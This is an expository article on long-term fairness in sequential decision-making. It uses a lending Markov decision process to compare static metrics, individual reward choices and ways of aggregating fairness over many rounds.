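# Long-term fairness in Markov decision processes: fairness objectives, fixed-threshold policies and fair equilibria

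## Why fairness has to be judged over time

Long-term fairness is the study of how repeated decisions about people, such as those made by lenders, colleges and employers, widen or narrow the gaps between social groups. Each decision changes the people who will be judged later. A borrower who repays comes back with a better credit score, and an applicant whom a college rejects looks for work without the degree. Early research on fairness in machine learning mostly ignored this feedback and judged a decision rule only by comparing its decisions across groups in a fixed set of applicants. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) surveys later work that accounts for changes over time.

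The field's usual example is a bank that lends repeatedly to two groups. The groups start with different credit scores, and the bank's decisions change those scores.

### The bank as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions whose results depend partly on chance. In the bank example, the *state* is what the bank knows about an applicant, namely a credit score and a group. (A state can also describe a whole population by the share of people at each score.) The *actions* are to approve or refuse the loan. The *transition probabilities*, or *dynamics*, give the chance of each next state after each action. For example, an applicant at 640 who gets a loan might have a 0.8 chance of repaying and moving up to 715, and a 0.2 chance of defaulting and dropping to 490. The *reward* is what the decision-maker gains or loses, so the bank earns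 interest on a repaid loan and takes a loss on a defaulted one. The *starting distribution* is the share of applicants in each state before the first decision.

"Markov" means that the next state may depend only on the present state and action, so if an old default still matters, the modeller has to include it in the state.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Approve everyone at 620 or above" is a policy, and a very simple one, since every probability in it is 0 or 1. To compare policies, the bank adds up its rewards over time, and a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a profit of 100 counts as 90 if it arrives one round from now and as about 35 if it arrives in ten. The bank then looks for the policy with the largest expected total

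$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, set up lending in this way and add a second reward for the person judged, such as one point for each loan offer, because the bank's profit is no guide to whether applicants are better off.

### Two static metrics

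A static fairness metric compares the groups within a single round. Two of them recur throughout this literature.

*Demographic parity* holds when the groups receive the favourable decision at equal rates, $P(\text{approve}\mid A)=P(\text{approve}\mid B)$. A bank that approves 30 of 100 applicants from group A and 60 of 200 from group B satisfies it, because both approval rates are 30%.

*Equality of opportunity* holds when qualified members of each group receive the favourable decision at equal rates, $P(\text{approve}\mid \text{would repay},A)=P(\text{approve}\mid \text{would repay},B)$. Suppose 40 of A's applicants and 160 of B's would repay. A bank that approves 30 of the 40 and 120 of the 160 satisfies the criterion, because both rates are 75%. Researchers also call this approval rate among qualified applicants the true positive rate.

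A policy can satisfy equality of opportunity but violate demographic parity when the groups differ in how many members are qualified. Suppose the bank in the second example approves nobody else. Its overall approval rates are then 30% for A and 60% for B, which violates demographic parity. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) make the same point about hiring in *The Long Arc of Fairness*. If more qualified men than qualified women apply, unequal hiring rates can satisfy equality of opportunity but not demographic parity.

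Neither formula includes time. Schwöbel and Remmers object that such metrics take the difference between the groups as given and don't account for how it arose or how a decision will affect it. A bank with perfect foresight would approve exactly the people who will repay, and so would satisfy equality of opportunity. But if people need wealth to repay, the bank would never lend to poorer families, who would then have no chance to build that wealth.

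### What one round of lending does to scores

One might still hope that a static metric, imposed as a constraint on the bank, at least pushes in the right direction. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that it need not. Their model runs for one round. Each applicant has a score, and the score fixes the probability $p$ of repaying. In their simulations repayment raises the score by 75 points, default lowers it by 150, and refusal leaves it alone. A loan therefore changes the borrower's score on average by

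$$75p-150(1-p),$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above two thirds.

As a hypothetical example, suppose group A, the disadvantaged group, has 100 members. Twenty repay with probability 0.9, and a loan raises their scores by an average of 52.5 points. Thirty repay with probability 0.7 and gain an average of 7.5 points, while fifty repay with probability 0.5 and lose an average of 37.5 points. The bank approves the safest applicants first and chooses at random among equally safe ones.

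| Members of A approved | Change in A's mean score |
|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 50 | +12.75 |
| 56 | +10.5 |
| 84 | 0 |
| 100 | −6 |

Liu and colleagues call this relation the outcome curve. As lending increases, the benefit to the group grows, then shrinks, and eventually turns into harm.

Suppose a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns. The bank then breaks even at $p=0.8$, so without a fairness constraint it approves only the twenty safest members of A. At that point on the curve, A's mean score rises by 10.5 points. Liu and colleagues prove that an unconstrained bank never lowers a group's mean score if every loan worth making for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. That condition holds here because the bank's break-even point of 0.8 is above two thirds, the repayment probability above which a loan raises the borrower's expected score.

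Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. Suppose group B makes up 82% of the population, and 90% of its members are good risks, who repay with probability 0.9, while the rest repay with probability 0.5. To lend to all of B's good risks, the bank must also approve 90% of A. It does so because B is so much larger that the profit there outweighs the losses on A's weakest borrowers, and A's mean score falls by 2.25 points. If only 84% of B were good risks, the bank would approve 84% of each group and A's mean would not change. If instead A made up 30% of the population, with B's mix of borrowers as in the first case, losses on A would weigh more. The bank would then approve only 50% of each group, and A's mean would rise by 12.75 points, a better result for A than under pure profit-seeking. The effect of the same constraint on A therefore depends on B's mix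 of borrowers and the groups' relative sizes, even when A's own mix stays the same.

Equality of opportunity also harms A in this example. With A back at 18%, the bank approves about 93% of A and the mean falls by about 3.2 points. Liu and colleagues found that neither metric is always better for the disadvantaged group. In some settings parity harms the group while equality of opportunity helps it, and in others the reverse is true. Equality of opportunity can also lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximized profit, which happens when scores within that group are very unequal.

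They then ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with white and black borrowers as the two groups. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the black group's mean score. When the ratio was ten to one, it did not, because the bank lent more cautiously to everyone. Equality of opportunity did not lower the mean in either case.

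The score distributions and repayment rates in that exercise are real, but the 75 and the 150 are assumptions, and the point at which lending turns harmful depends directly on them. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about what parity would have done to actual borrowers in 2003, but it is enough to refute the idea that a fairness constraint is safe by construction. A more awkward assumption concerns refusal. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, point out that the model counts no harm from turning away someone who would have repaid, although a refusal may itself cause financial trouble. Liu and colleagues reply that the harm does appear, as a growing gap between the groups, and that a small change to the model would include it directly. They also note that if the bank systematically underestimates A's scores, it lends A too little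 to begin with, which leaves more room for a constraint to help.

### What many rounds add

Liu and colleagues deliberately studied only one round of lending. They argue that designers tend to review a system after a known period, and that over longer periods the wider economy might outweigh the effect of lending. Still, small effects can compound. In a simple example from Creager and colleagues, approval raises a person's score, refusal lowers it, and the bank keeps applying one cutoff. The scores of the group that starts higher may then keep rising while the other group's fall.

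In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues simulated the lending problem over time. Srinivasan (2020), a co-author, describes the work in *ML-fairness-gym*, comparing two simulated banks over 100 steps. One maximised profit, and the other did so subject to equality of opportunity, which sometimes meant using a lower cutoff for the group with lower scores. The constrained bank gave that group significantly more loans than the profit-maximiser did, but the group's scores fell further and the credit gap grew wider. Srinivasan leaves open which bank served the group better, because the answer depends on whether one judges by loans or by scores.

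They also found that equal true positive rates in every round need not give equal true positive rates overall. Suppose the bank approves 50% of qualified applicants in both groups in year one, and 90% in both in year two. If group A has 300 qualified applicants in the first year and 100 in the second, while group B has 100 and then 300, the two-year rates are 60% for A and 80% for B. The bank satisfies the metric each year, but A's overall rate is lower because more of its qualified applicants applied in the year with the lower approval rate. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data does not hold in the data as a whole.

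The credit gap can also narrow. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) extends the same lending problem by making repayment depend on a hidden trait as well as on the score. In that setting, a learned policy narrowed the gap while keeping true positive rates high in both groups.

The newest simulation, *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), adds changes in how often each group applies for loans. Among its 12,000 men and 12,000 women, approvals encourage a group to apply again, and richer groups apply more. A bank that learned to equalise true positive rates did so early. The fairness term then had nothing left to correct, and the bank behaved almost like one trained on profit alone. The final gap in mean wealth was about 1,087 units, against 1,181 for the profit-only bank. Men had started out wealthier, and they filed four times as many applications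 as women over the run. Penalising the wealth gap itself shrank it to about 47 units, while the bank kept roughly two thirds of the maximum profit.

This seems to be a second way for a static metric to fail, although Palit and colleagues present it as the delayed harm that Liu and colleagues had described. In the simulator Palit and colleagues use, a default does not reduce the borrower's wealth, so lending too much cannot hurt anyone. The gap has to come from who applies and who gets approved.

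### Three separate questions

These results conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different kinds of fairness. *Per-round fairness* means that the bank treats the groups equally in each round, by a static metric. *Cumulative fairness* means that the groups' total benefits over time, such as loans received, are equal. *End-state fairness* depends on where the population ends up, for instance whether the groups are equally likely to repay once their scores reach an equilibrium, a state that no longer changes from round to round.

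A bank can achieve per-round fairness without cumulative fairness, as in the two-year example. In Eutopia, the bank achieved per-round fairness but left a large gap in wealth at the end. The reverse also happens. In simulations from *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), the groups' loan and repayment rates are far apart over the first 20 steps but end up close together. In the simulations of *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), a bank under equality of opportunity actively harmed one group at first, but both groups eventually reached a better state. Without the constraint, the disadvantaged group stagnated. So a fall in a group's mean score after one round, of the kind Liu and colleagues identified, is a real harm, but it doesn't show that the group will be worse off in the long run.

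What happens before the end state also matters. The people whom the bank refuses in the first 20 rounds are not compensated when later applicants enjoy equal rates. The end state may also not last. In the model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), chance alone temporarily separates groups that are equally placed, and a very small network advantage for one group can make the separation last.

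All this suggests that the analyst should start with the model, because the same constraint raised or lowered A's mean score depending on facts about the population that only a model makes explicit. Next, the analyst chooses a metric by specifying which benefit to count and over what period. The objective then combines that metric with the bank's profit, either as a limit the bank must respect or as a penalty it weighs against its gains. The analyst can solve for a policy only after defining all three. The last step is to check the equilibrium by running the policy forward until the population stops changing and comparing the groups there. A policy can satisfy its constraint exactly and still fail this check, since equal loans do not guarantee equal ability to repay. If it fails, the analyst has to change the metric or the objective.

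## Modelling the applicant: states, transitions and individual rewards

To assess whether a lending policy is fair over time, a modeller first has to specify what the bank records about an applicant, how each decision changes that record, what the bank gains, and what the applicant gains. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2021), a later version of *Fairness with Dynamics*, specifies all four in a small loan MDP. The model's assumptions are few enough to check by hand, and the assumption about what the applicant gains determines what "equal treatment" means.

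### What the bank records

Each applicant in the loan MDP has a true probability $p$ of repaying, which the bank cannot see. The bank has only a belief about $p$, in the form of a Beta distribution. This is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Roughly, $a$ counts the repayments on the applicant's file and $b$ counts the defaults, with a small starting amount in each for the bank's opinion before the first loan. The bank's estimate of the chance of repayment is the average of the belief,

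$$\frac{a}{a+b},$$

so an applicant at Beta(3, 2) has an estimated chance of 0.6.

The state consists of $a$, $b$ and the applicant's group. The group never changes, and both groups follow the same update rules, so they differ only in their members' starting values of $a$ and $b$.

Two numbers carry more information than a single score would. Beta(3, 1) and Beta(30, 10) both have a mean of 0.75, but their standard deviations, which measure the bank's uncertainty, are about 0.19 and 0.07. The two numbers also summarise the whole repayment history, so the next state depends only on the present one, as an MDP requires.

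Wen and colleagues fitted the starting beliefs to American credit scores, which gave an average chance of repayment of about 0.76 for the majority group (white applicants) and 0.50 for the minority group (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants together). Before the simulation begins, every majority applicant receives ten loans and every minority applicant receives seven, both guessed numbers, so that the bank knows less about minority applicants.

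### What each decision does to the record

If the bank lends, a repayment adds 1 to $a$ and a default adds 1 to $b$. A refusal adds a penalty $\tau$ to $b$, and Wen and colleagues set $\tau$ at 0.1. An applicant who starts at Beta(3, 2) moves to Beta(4, 2) after repaying one loan, to Beta(4, 3) after defaulting on the next, and to Beta(4, 3.1) after a refusal.

| Event | Belief afterwards | Estimated chance of repaying |
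|---|---|---|
| Start | Beta(3, 2) | 0.600 |
| Repayment | Beta(4, 2) | 0.667 |
| Default | Beta(4, 3) | 0.571 |
| Refusal | Beta(4, 3.1) | 0.563 |

Unlike a repayment or a default, a refusal gives the bank no evidence about $p$. The last drop in the table instead reflects an assumption that refusal damages the applicant's finances and makes future repayment less likely. With $\tau=0.1$, ten refusals leave a file in the same state as one default.

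A refusal always lowers an applicant's estimated chance of repaying, but a loan leaves it unchanged on average. An applicant at Beta(3, 2), whose estimate is 0.6, moves to 0.667 with probability 0.6 and to 0.5 with probability 0.4, and $0.6\times0.667+0.4\times0.5=0.6$. Wen and colleagues wanted to study harmful refusals, and under their transitions only refusals can cause harm, so the harm from too much lending that Liu and colleagues found cannot arise.

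The penalty is also larger for people with short credit histories. One refusal lowers the mean of Beta(3, 2) from 0.600 to 0.588, but lowers that of Beta(30, 20) only to 0.599. A group with less recorded history therefore loses more from each refusal, even though $\tau$ is the same for everyone. This might be realistic, since people with little credit history may have few other lenders. But in the model it is a by-product of the arithmetic, and nobody has argued for it.

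Other models work with the score directly. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) runs simulations that add 75 points for a repayment and remove 150 for a default, as Liu and colleagues did, but also remove 50 for a refusal. Liu and colleagues set the effect of a refusal to zero, reasoning that a declined application lowers a real credit score only a little compared with a default. The penalty for a refusal, as a fraction of the penalty for a default, is therefore assumed to be zero in one model, a tenth in another and a third in the latest.

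### What the bank gains

A repaid loan earns interest, and a default loses the principal, which Wen and colleagues set to 1. The bank's reward for making a loan is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{profit}]-k\,\mathrm{SD}[\text{profit}],$$

where SD is the standard deviation and $k$ sets how much the bank dislikes risk. At their interest rate of about 17.3%, a loan to someone with a 0.9 chance of repaying has an expected profit of $0.9\times0.173-0.1\times1$, or about 0.056 per unit lent. A bank that ignored risk and looked only one round ahead would lend whenever the estimated chance was above about 0.85.

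Risk aversion can lead the bank to treat people differently even when they are equally likely to repay. Suppose $k=1$ and two applicants both have an estimated repayment probability of 0.9, one with a short file at Beta(9, 1) and the other with a long file at Beta(90, 10). If the bank measures risk by how unsure it is of each person's repayment probability, the penalty is about 0.106 for the short file and 0.035 for the long one. The rewards are then −0.050 and +0.021, so the bank refuses the applicant with the short file. If minorities tend to have shorter files, the bank will refuse more of them, and their files will stay short because the bank sees whether someone repays only after it lends to them.

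The published formula seems not to capture this. It uses the standard deviation of the repayment outcome for a single loan, and both applicants have the same odds of repaying, so both would receive the same penalty. The value of $k$ is also only 0.01, which on this reading moves the one-round break-even point from about 0.852 to 0.856. The idea is sound, but a modeller studying it should apply the penalty to the spread of the belief and use a larger $k$.

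A badly chosen reward for the bank can favour making applicants worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues compare a lender that counts only its gains and losses on loans with one that aims for accuracy, and so also counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error. They then simulate a setting in which scores can only fall, and only after a default. As the lender gave fairness more weight and approved more Black applicants, the average chance of repayment among Black applicants dropped. The lender still did better on accuracy, because more of its later refusals were correct, but it did not do better when only gains and losses on loans were counted.

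### Why the applicant has a separate reward

In the loan MDP, the applicant receives 1 for a loan offer and 0 for a refusal. The bank maximises its own reward, and the fairness condition applies to the applicants' rewards, which Wen and colleagues discount and sum over time.

Using the bank's profit for both purposes can hide unequal access to loans. Suppose each group has 100 applicants. The bank makes 20 loans to group A with an expected profit of 3 each, and 60 loans to group B with an expected profit of 1 each. It expects to earn 60 from each group, so a condition requiring equal profit would be satisfied even though members of B are three times as likely to get a loan. Wen and colleagues add that the distinction between the bank's profit and individual rewards matters more in a dynamic model, where the consequences of an unfair decision can build up.

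Prediction metrics are not a full substitute for the applicant's reward either. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis et al., 2026) took the lending policies for a German credit dataset that offered the best trade-offs between accuracy and equality of opportunity, and scored them again by the bank's expected profit and by how applicants' utility was spread across groups. Those policies covered only a small and often inferior part of what the bank could have achieved by choosing policies by profit and applicant utility from the start.

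The reward of 1 per loan offer is *state-independent* because it depends on the decision but not on the applicant's state. Applicants at Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 2) both receive 1 for a loan offer. With such a reward, at least one policy always satisfies demographic parity, because the bank can approve everyone with the same probability. If that probability is 0.3, both groups average 0.3 points in every round.

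If the reward depends on the state, there may be no fair policy. Wen and colleagues prove this with a small MDP. After one round, every member of the majority moves to a state that gives a reward of 1 in each later round. Every member of the minority moves to one of two states, depending on the decision, but both give a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, the majority's discounted average reward is 0.5 and the minority's is 0, whatever the decision-maker does.

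State-independence simplifies the mathematics, but it rules out cases where the same loan helps one borrower and harms another. Whether this matters depends on how loans affect borrowers in practice.

### Candidate rewards for one applicant

Suppose an applicant repays with probability 0.6, and the score changes are again +75 and −150. The expected change in score from a loan is

$$0.6\times75-0.4\times150=-15.$$

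Approving this person counts as +1 if the reward is one point per loan, but as −15 if the reward is the change in score and refusal is harmless. The table adds other possible rewards, and its last column gives the repayment probability above which approval counts as a benefit.

| Individual reward | If approved | If refused | Net benefit of approval | Positive when $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
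| 1 per loan | 1 | 0 | +1 | always positive |
| 1 per loan to someone who will repay | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 1 per correct decision | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| Change in score, refusal harmless | −15 | 0 | −15 | 0.667 |
| Change in score, refusal removes 50 | −15 | −50 | +35 | 0.444 |
| Present qualification | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | never positive |

The two score rows have opposite signs because they make different assumptions about refusal, while the loan has the same effect on the borrower in both. The size of the gain from repayment matters just as much. Valdrighi and colleagues also ran their simulations with gains of 37.5 and 150 points, keeping the loss at 150. If refusal is harmless, those gains would change the −15 to −37.5 and +30 respectively.

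Rewarding loans to qualified people requires a definition of "qualified". In the table, an applicant is qualified if they will repay. Wen and colleagues instead call an applicant qualified if the true probability $p$ is at or above a cutoff. Under that definition, our applicant's loan counts in full if the cutoff is 0.5 and not at all if it is 0.7.

Valdrighi and colleagues describe the applicant's side in costs instead of gains, with one number for each combination of decision and outcome. Each such set of numbers is a cost matrix, and they study two of them, in which $\zeta$ is some positive amount:

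| Cost matrix | Refused, would have repaid | Refused, would have defaulted | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection cost | $\zeta$ | $\zeta$ | 0 |
| False-negative cost | $\zeta$ | 0 | 0 |

The rejection cost $B^{\text{rej}}$ is $\zeta$ for every refused applicant, so equal average costs across groups mean equal refusal rates, which is demographic parity. The false-negative cost $B^{\text{fn}}$ applies only to refused applicants who would have repaid. With $\zeta=1$, approving our applicant reduces the rejection cost by 1 and the false-negative cost by 0.6, the same net benefits as in the first two rows of the table.

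Equal false-negative costs are not quite the same as equality of opportunity. The bank described earlier satisfied equality of opportunity by approving 30 of group A's 40 qualified applicants and 120 of group B's 160. It refused 10 qualified people among A's 100 applicants and 40 among B's 200, so the false-negative cost, averaged over the whole group, is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. B's cost is higher because a larger share of its applicants are qualified and can therefore be wrongly refused.

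The false-negative cost has a worse problem when decisions change the applicant's chance of repaying. Suppose a refusal lowers our applicant's chance from 0.6 to 0.1, while a default would lower it only to 0.4. If the bank refuses twice, the expected cost in the second round is 0.1. If it approves the first time, there is a 0.4 chance of default, after which the bank refuses someone with a 0.4 chance of repaying, for an expected cost of $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. An applicant who repays gets another loan and bears no cost. Refusing first leads to a lower second-round cost because it makes the applicant so unlikely to repay that a second refusal rarely counts as a mistake. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this perverse result cannot occur if a refusal lowers the score no more than a default does. Their simulations meet that condition, since a refusal lowers the score by 50 and a default by 150.

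They also extend the analysis to matrices that assign different costs to the two kinds of refusal. If refusing someone who would repay costs 1 and refusing someone who would default costs 0.4, refusing our applicant costs $0.6\times1+0.4\times0.4=0.76$. Approval has no cost in any of these matrices, so an applicant who borrows and defaults incurs no cost in that round. Lending that ruins borrowers would be counted only indirectly, when the bank later refuses them. For this reason, Valdrighi and colleagues check separately whether a loan raises the borrower's expected score.

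The remaining two rows of the table come from an earlier paper by the same authors, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026). In one, the applicant's reward is 1 whenever the decision matches the outcome, so a refusal counts as a benefit to someone who would have defaulted. That is defensible if default is ruinous, but odd if the person badly needed the money. The other reward is qualification itself, so fairness means that each group has the same share of people able to repay. The net benefit in the table is zero because a decision cannot change an applicant's present qualification, only what the applicant brings to later rounds. If the groups start with different qualification rates, no policy can make them equal in the first round, so equalising this reward makes sense only as a long-term goal.

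### What parity requires under each reward

The choice of reward also determines which policies count as equal treatment. Suppose groups A and B have 100 members each, and each member repays with probability 0.6 in A and 0.9 in B. A loan to a member of B raises their score by $0.9\times75-0.1\times150=52.5$ points on average. For each choice of reward, the table gives one policy that equalises the groups' average reward.

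| Reward to equalise | Loans to A | Loans to B | Average reward in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per loan | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| False-negative cost, $\zeta=1$ | 40 | 60 | −0.36 |
| Change in score, refusal harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in score, refusal removes 50 | 100 | 34 | about −15 |

If loan counts must be equal, the bank can approve half of each group. If false-negative costs must be equal, it has to refuse group A more often, since each refusal in group B is more likely to affect someone who would have repaid. If average score changes must be equal and refusal doesn't lower scores, the bank can't lend at all, because every loan to A lowers that group's average and every loan to B raises it. If refusal lowers a score by 50 points, the bank can approve all of A, but then only about a third of B.

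None of these policies is obviously the fair one. Under the third, the groups are equal because nobody benefits, and the fourth leaves both groups 15 points worse off. A reader who is told that the bank satisfies parity therefore learns very little without also knowing the reward.

A refusal may also harm members of one group more than another. Gupta and colleagues argue that refusing a qualified applicant can do more damage to someone from a disadvantaged group, who often has fewer alternatives. Suppose a refusal causes a loss of 2 to a member of A and 1 to a member of B. To equalise the groups' average losses, the bank must refuse A half as often as B, for example 20% of A and 40% of B. A regulator who looked only at approval rates would conclude that the bank favoured A, even though the average losses were equal.

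### Evidence for choosing a reward

Data could settle several of these disagreements, such as whether a refused applicant loses nothing or 50 points. Gupta and colleagues call for researchers to measure the utilities of everyone involved instead of leaving them implicit, but so far researchers have mostly guessed. Wen and colleagues chose the values for their dynamics by hand. They say that estimating them would have required data following people over time, and that their aim was to show what happens when a bank ignores dynamics, not to describe real lending.

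The most useful quantity for modelling the change in score is the difference between an applicant's later score after a loan and what it would have been after a refusal. A lender with a strict cutoff could estimate this by comparing the later scores of applicants just above and just below the cutoff, who are otherwise much alike. Credit bureaus keep scoring people after a refusal, so the comparison is feasible even though nobody learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid. At a cutoff where applicants repay with probability 0.6, the two assumptions about refusal would predict opposite results. Approved applicants would end up about 15 points below refused ones if refusal is harmless, and about 35 points above them if it removes 50 points. The comparison would reveal little about people far from the cutoff.

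To support a higher refusal cost $\zeta$ for one group, researchers would need to know what refused applicants did next. A larger $\zeta$ for A would be justified if A's refused applicants fared worse than B's, for example if most of A's borrowed at several times the interest rate or missed rent while most of B's found another bank within a month.

Counting loans is practical because the bank already has the data. It is also a reasonable measure when a default costs the borrower little, as in the Eutopia simulator. When default is expensive, a borrower's finances can steadily worsen even as their loan count rises, so the modeller needs a reward that includes the cost of default.

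Even perfect data would not fully settle whether to measure an applicant's reward by loans received or by changes in credit score. Credit scores help lenders predict repayment, and they matter to borrowers mainly because they affect what borrowers can do later. Someone with a 0.4 chance of default might sensibly borrow to pay for an operation. A modeller who counts loans accepts that person's judgement, while one who counts score changes overrules it.

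Gupta and colleagues propose computing the consequences of several definitions of fairness first, then letting the people affected use those results to choose among them. In their German credit example, the bank could keep about 98% of its maximum profit by using a separate cutoff for each group when the aim was to make the worse-off group as well off as possible. It kept less than 75% when the aim was to remove the utility gap between the groups entirely.

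## Turning a fairness metric into a long-run quantity

An individual reward describes what one decision does for one applicant. A bank makes many decisions over many rounds, so the modeller must also choose how to combine the rounds. Suppose a bank lends for two rounds and we count only the applicants who would repay.

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 of 100 approved | 0 of 10 approved |
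| Group B | 0 of 100 approved | 9 of 10 approved |

A's approval rates in the two rounds are 0.9 and 0, and B's are 0 and 0.9, so both average 0.45. But over both rounds the bank approved 90 of A's 110 qualified applicants, or 82%, and 9 of B's 110, or 8%. The averages are equal because they give the ten qualified applicants each group had in round two as much weight as the hundred it had in round one.

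### Following people from the start

Wen and colleagues sort people by group before the first decision and then follow them. If $\rho(s,a)$ is the individual reward, the long-run reward of group $z$ is

$$\rho_z=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\rho(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0\in z\right].$$

A policy satisfies discounted demographic parity if $|\rho_A-\rho_B|\le\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance.

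The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, so with a reward of 1 per loan, $\rho_z$ is an approval rate averaged over time, with more weight on early rounds. At $\gamma=0.9$, the first ten rounds account for about 65% of the weight. The same weights define the policy's *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time spent in each state-action pair. If decisions never changed the population, the condition would reduce to ordinary demographic parity.

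The bank can make up for early refusals later, but the discount factor limits how long it can wait. Suppose the bank approves half of A in every round and nobody in B for the first five rounds. At $\gamma=0.9$, the two groups' discounted approval rates are equal if the bank then approves about 85% of B in every later round. After six rounds of exclusion it would have to approve 94%, and after seven no approval rate is high enough. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bank could exclude B for 68 rounds and still make up the difference.

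For equality of opportunity, Wen and colleagues apply the same condition only to people who are qualified at the start. The comparison leaves out anyone who becomes qualified later, so the bank could refuse every such person in group B without violating the condition. The comparison still includes people who start out qualified and later lose the ability to repay, so the bank can't improve its figures by making qualified people unqualified.

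Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, give each group its own MDP. The groups share the same states, actions and discount factor, but their starting distributions, transitions and rewards may differ. *Return parity* holds when

$$\left|\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_A(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_B(s_t,a_t)\Big]\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

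Later gains can again offset early losses. However, the factor $1-\gamma$ is missing, so the same tolerance allows a different steady gap per round. A steady gap of 0.05 per round adds up to 0.5 at $\gamma=0.9$ and to 5 at $\gamma=0.99$.

A more important difference is that Chi and colleagues use the same reward for the decision-maker's objective and for the fairness constraint. The decision-maker maximises a weighted sum of the groups' returns and must also keep those returns close together. This suits a recommender system, where the reward can be the user's rating, but not a bank whose reward is only its profit.

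Chi and colleagues show that return parity, like parity of state-dependent individual rewards, is sometimes impossible. They also prove an upper limit on the gap, which is the sum of three differences divided by $1-\gamma$:

- how differently the groups are rewarded for the same state and action;
- how differently the policies treat members of the two groups in the same state;
- how differently the groups are spread over the states.

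If both groups have the same rewards and the same policy, any gap between them comes from the difference in their states. A bank that treats identical applicants the same way can still leave a large gap, because the groups may spend their time at different credit scores.

### A limit on every round

A stricter approach is to limit the gap in each round separately:

$$|\Delta_t|=|\mu_t^A-\mu_t^B|\le\omega\quad\text{for every }t,$$

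where $\mu_t^z$ is group $z$'s average benefit in round $t$. Valdrighi and colleagues state the long-term problem in this form. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, require demographic parity or equality of opportunity at every step, while the decision-maker maximises its undiscounted total reward over a fixed number of steps.

The two-round bank has a gap of 0.9 in each round, and the second gap does not cancel the first. Discounting does not affect the limit on the gap, which is the same in round 50 as in round one. For equality of opportunity, the comparison in each round includes only the people who are qualified in that round, so people who qualify late are counted from then on.

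If each group's membership is fixed and the reward is 1 per loan, a per-round limit of $\omega$ on the gap between groups guarantees discounted demographic parity with the same tolerance, because an average of gaps no larger than $\omega$ cannot exceed $\omega$. But the limit guarantees nothing about total approvals when the number of applicants varies, as in the earlier example of Simpson's paradox.

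A per-round limit also fails to protect people from loans that harm them, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. They attribute the harm that Liu and colleagues found to a mismatch between the institution's reward and the groups' well-being, which a fairness constraint does not remove. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that a bank that plans ahead can at least steer the population towards states where parity reduces its reward less, for instance by lending early to people whose scores are likely to rise.

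These limits apply to expected rates, but an auditor sees actual approvals. If a bank approves each of ten qualified applicants with probability 0.5, the actual approval rate has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so seven approvals in one group of ten and three in another would be weak evidence of unequal treatment. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) similarly notes that hiring acceptance rates of two thirds and one third mean little after a few interviews but suggest bias after a thousand. It therefore studies *periodic fairness*, which requires the groups' rates to be close each time the number of decisions reaches a multiple of some $N$, but allows them to differ more between checks.

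### Pooling the rounds

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, add up the rounds before taking a ratio. In each round, a group has a *supply* $S_g$, the benefit it receives, and a *demand* $D_g$, its need for that benefit. For equality of opportunity, demand is the number of qualified applicants and supply is the number of them whom the bank approves. The group's long-term benefit rate is

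$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}S_g(s_t,a_t)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}D_g(s_t,a_t)\right]}.$$

The policy's bias is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. Xu and colleagues call the metric Equal Long-term Benefit Rate, or ELBERT.

The next table applies several calculations to the two-round bank. The row for loans per original applicant assumes that the ten people in round two are among the hundred from round one.

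| How the rounds are combined | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of round rates, no discounting | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Average of round rates, $\gamma=0.9$ | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Average of round rates, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Loans per original applicant per round | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.405 |
| Pooled rate, no discounting | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Pooled rate, $\gamma=0.9$ | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.75 |

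Discounting breaks the tie between the average rates because A's good round came first. It barely changes the pooled rates, since it shrinks both supply and demand in round two.

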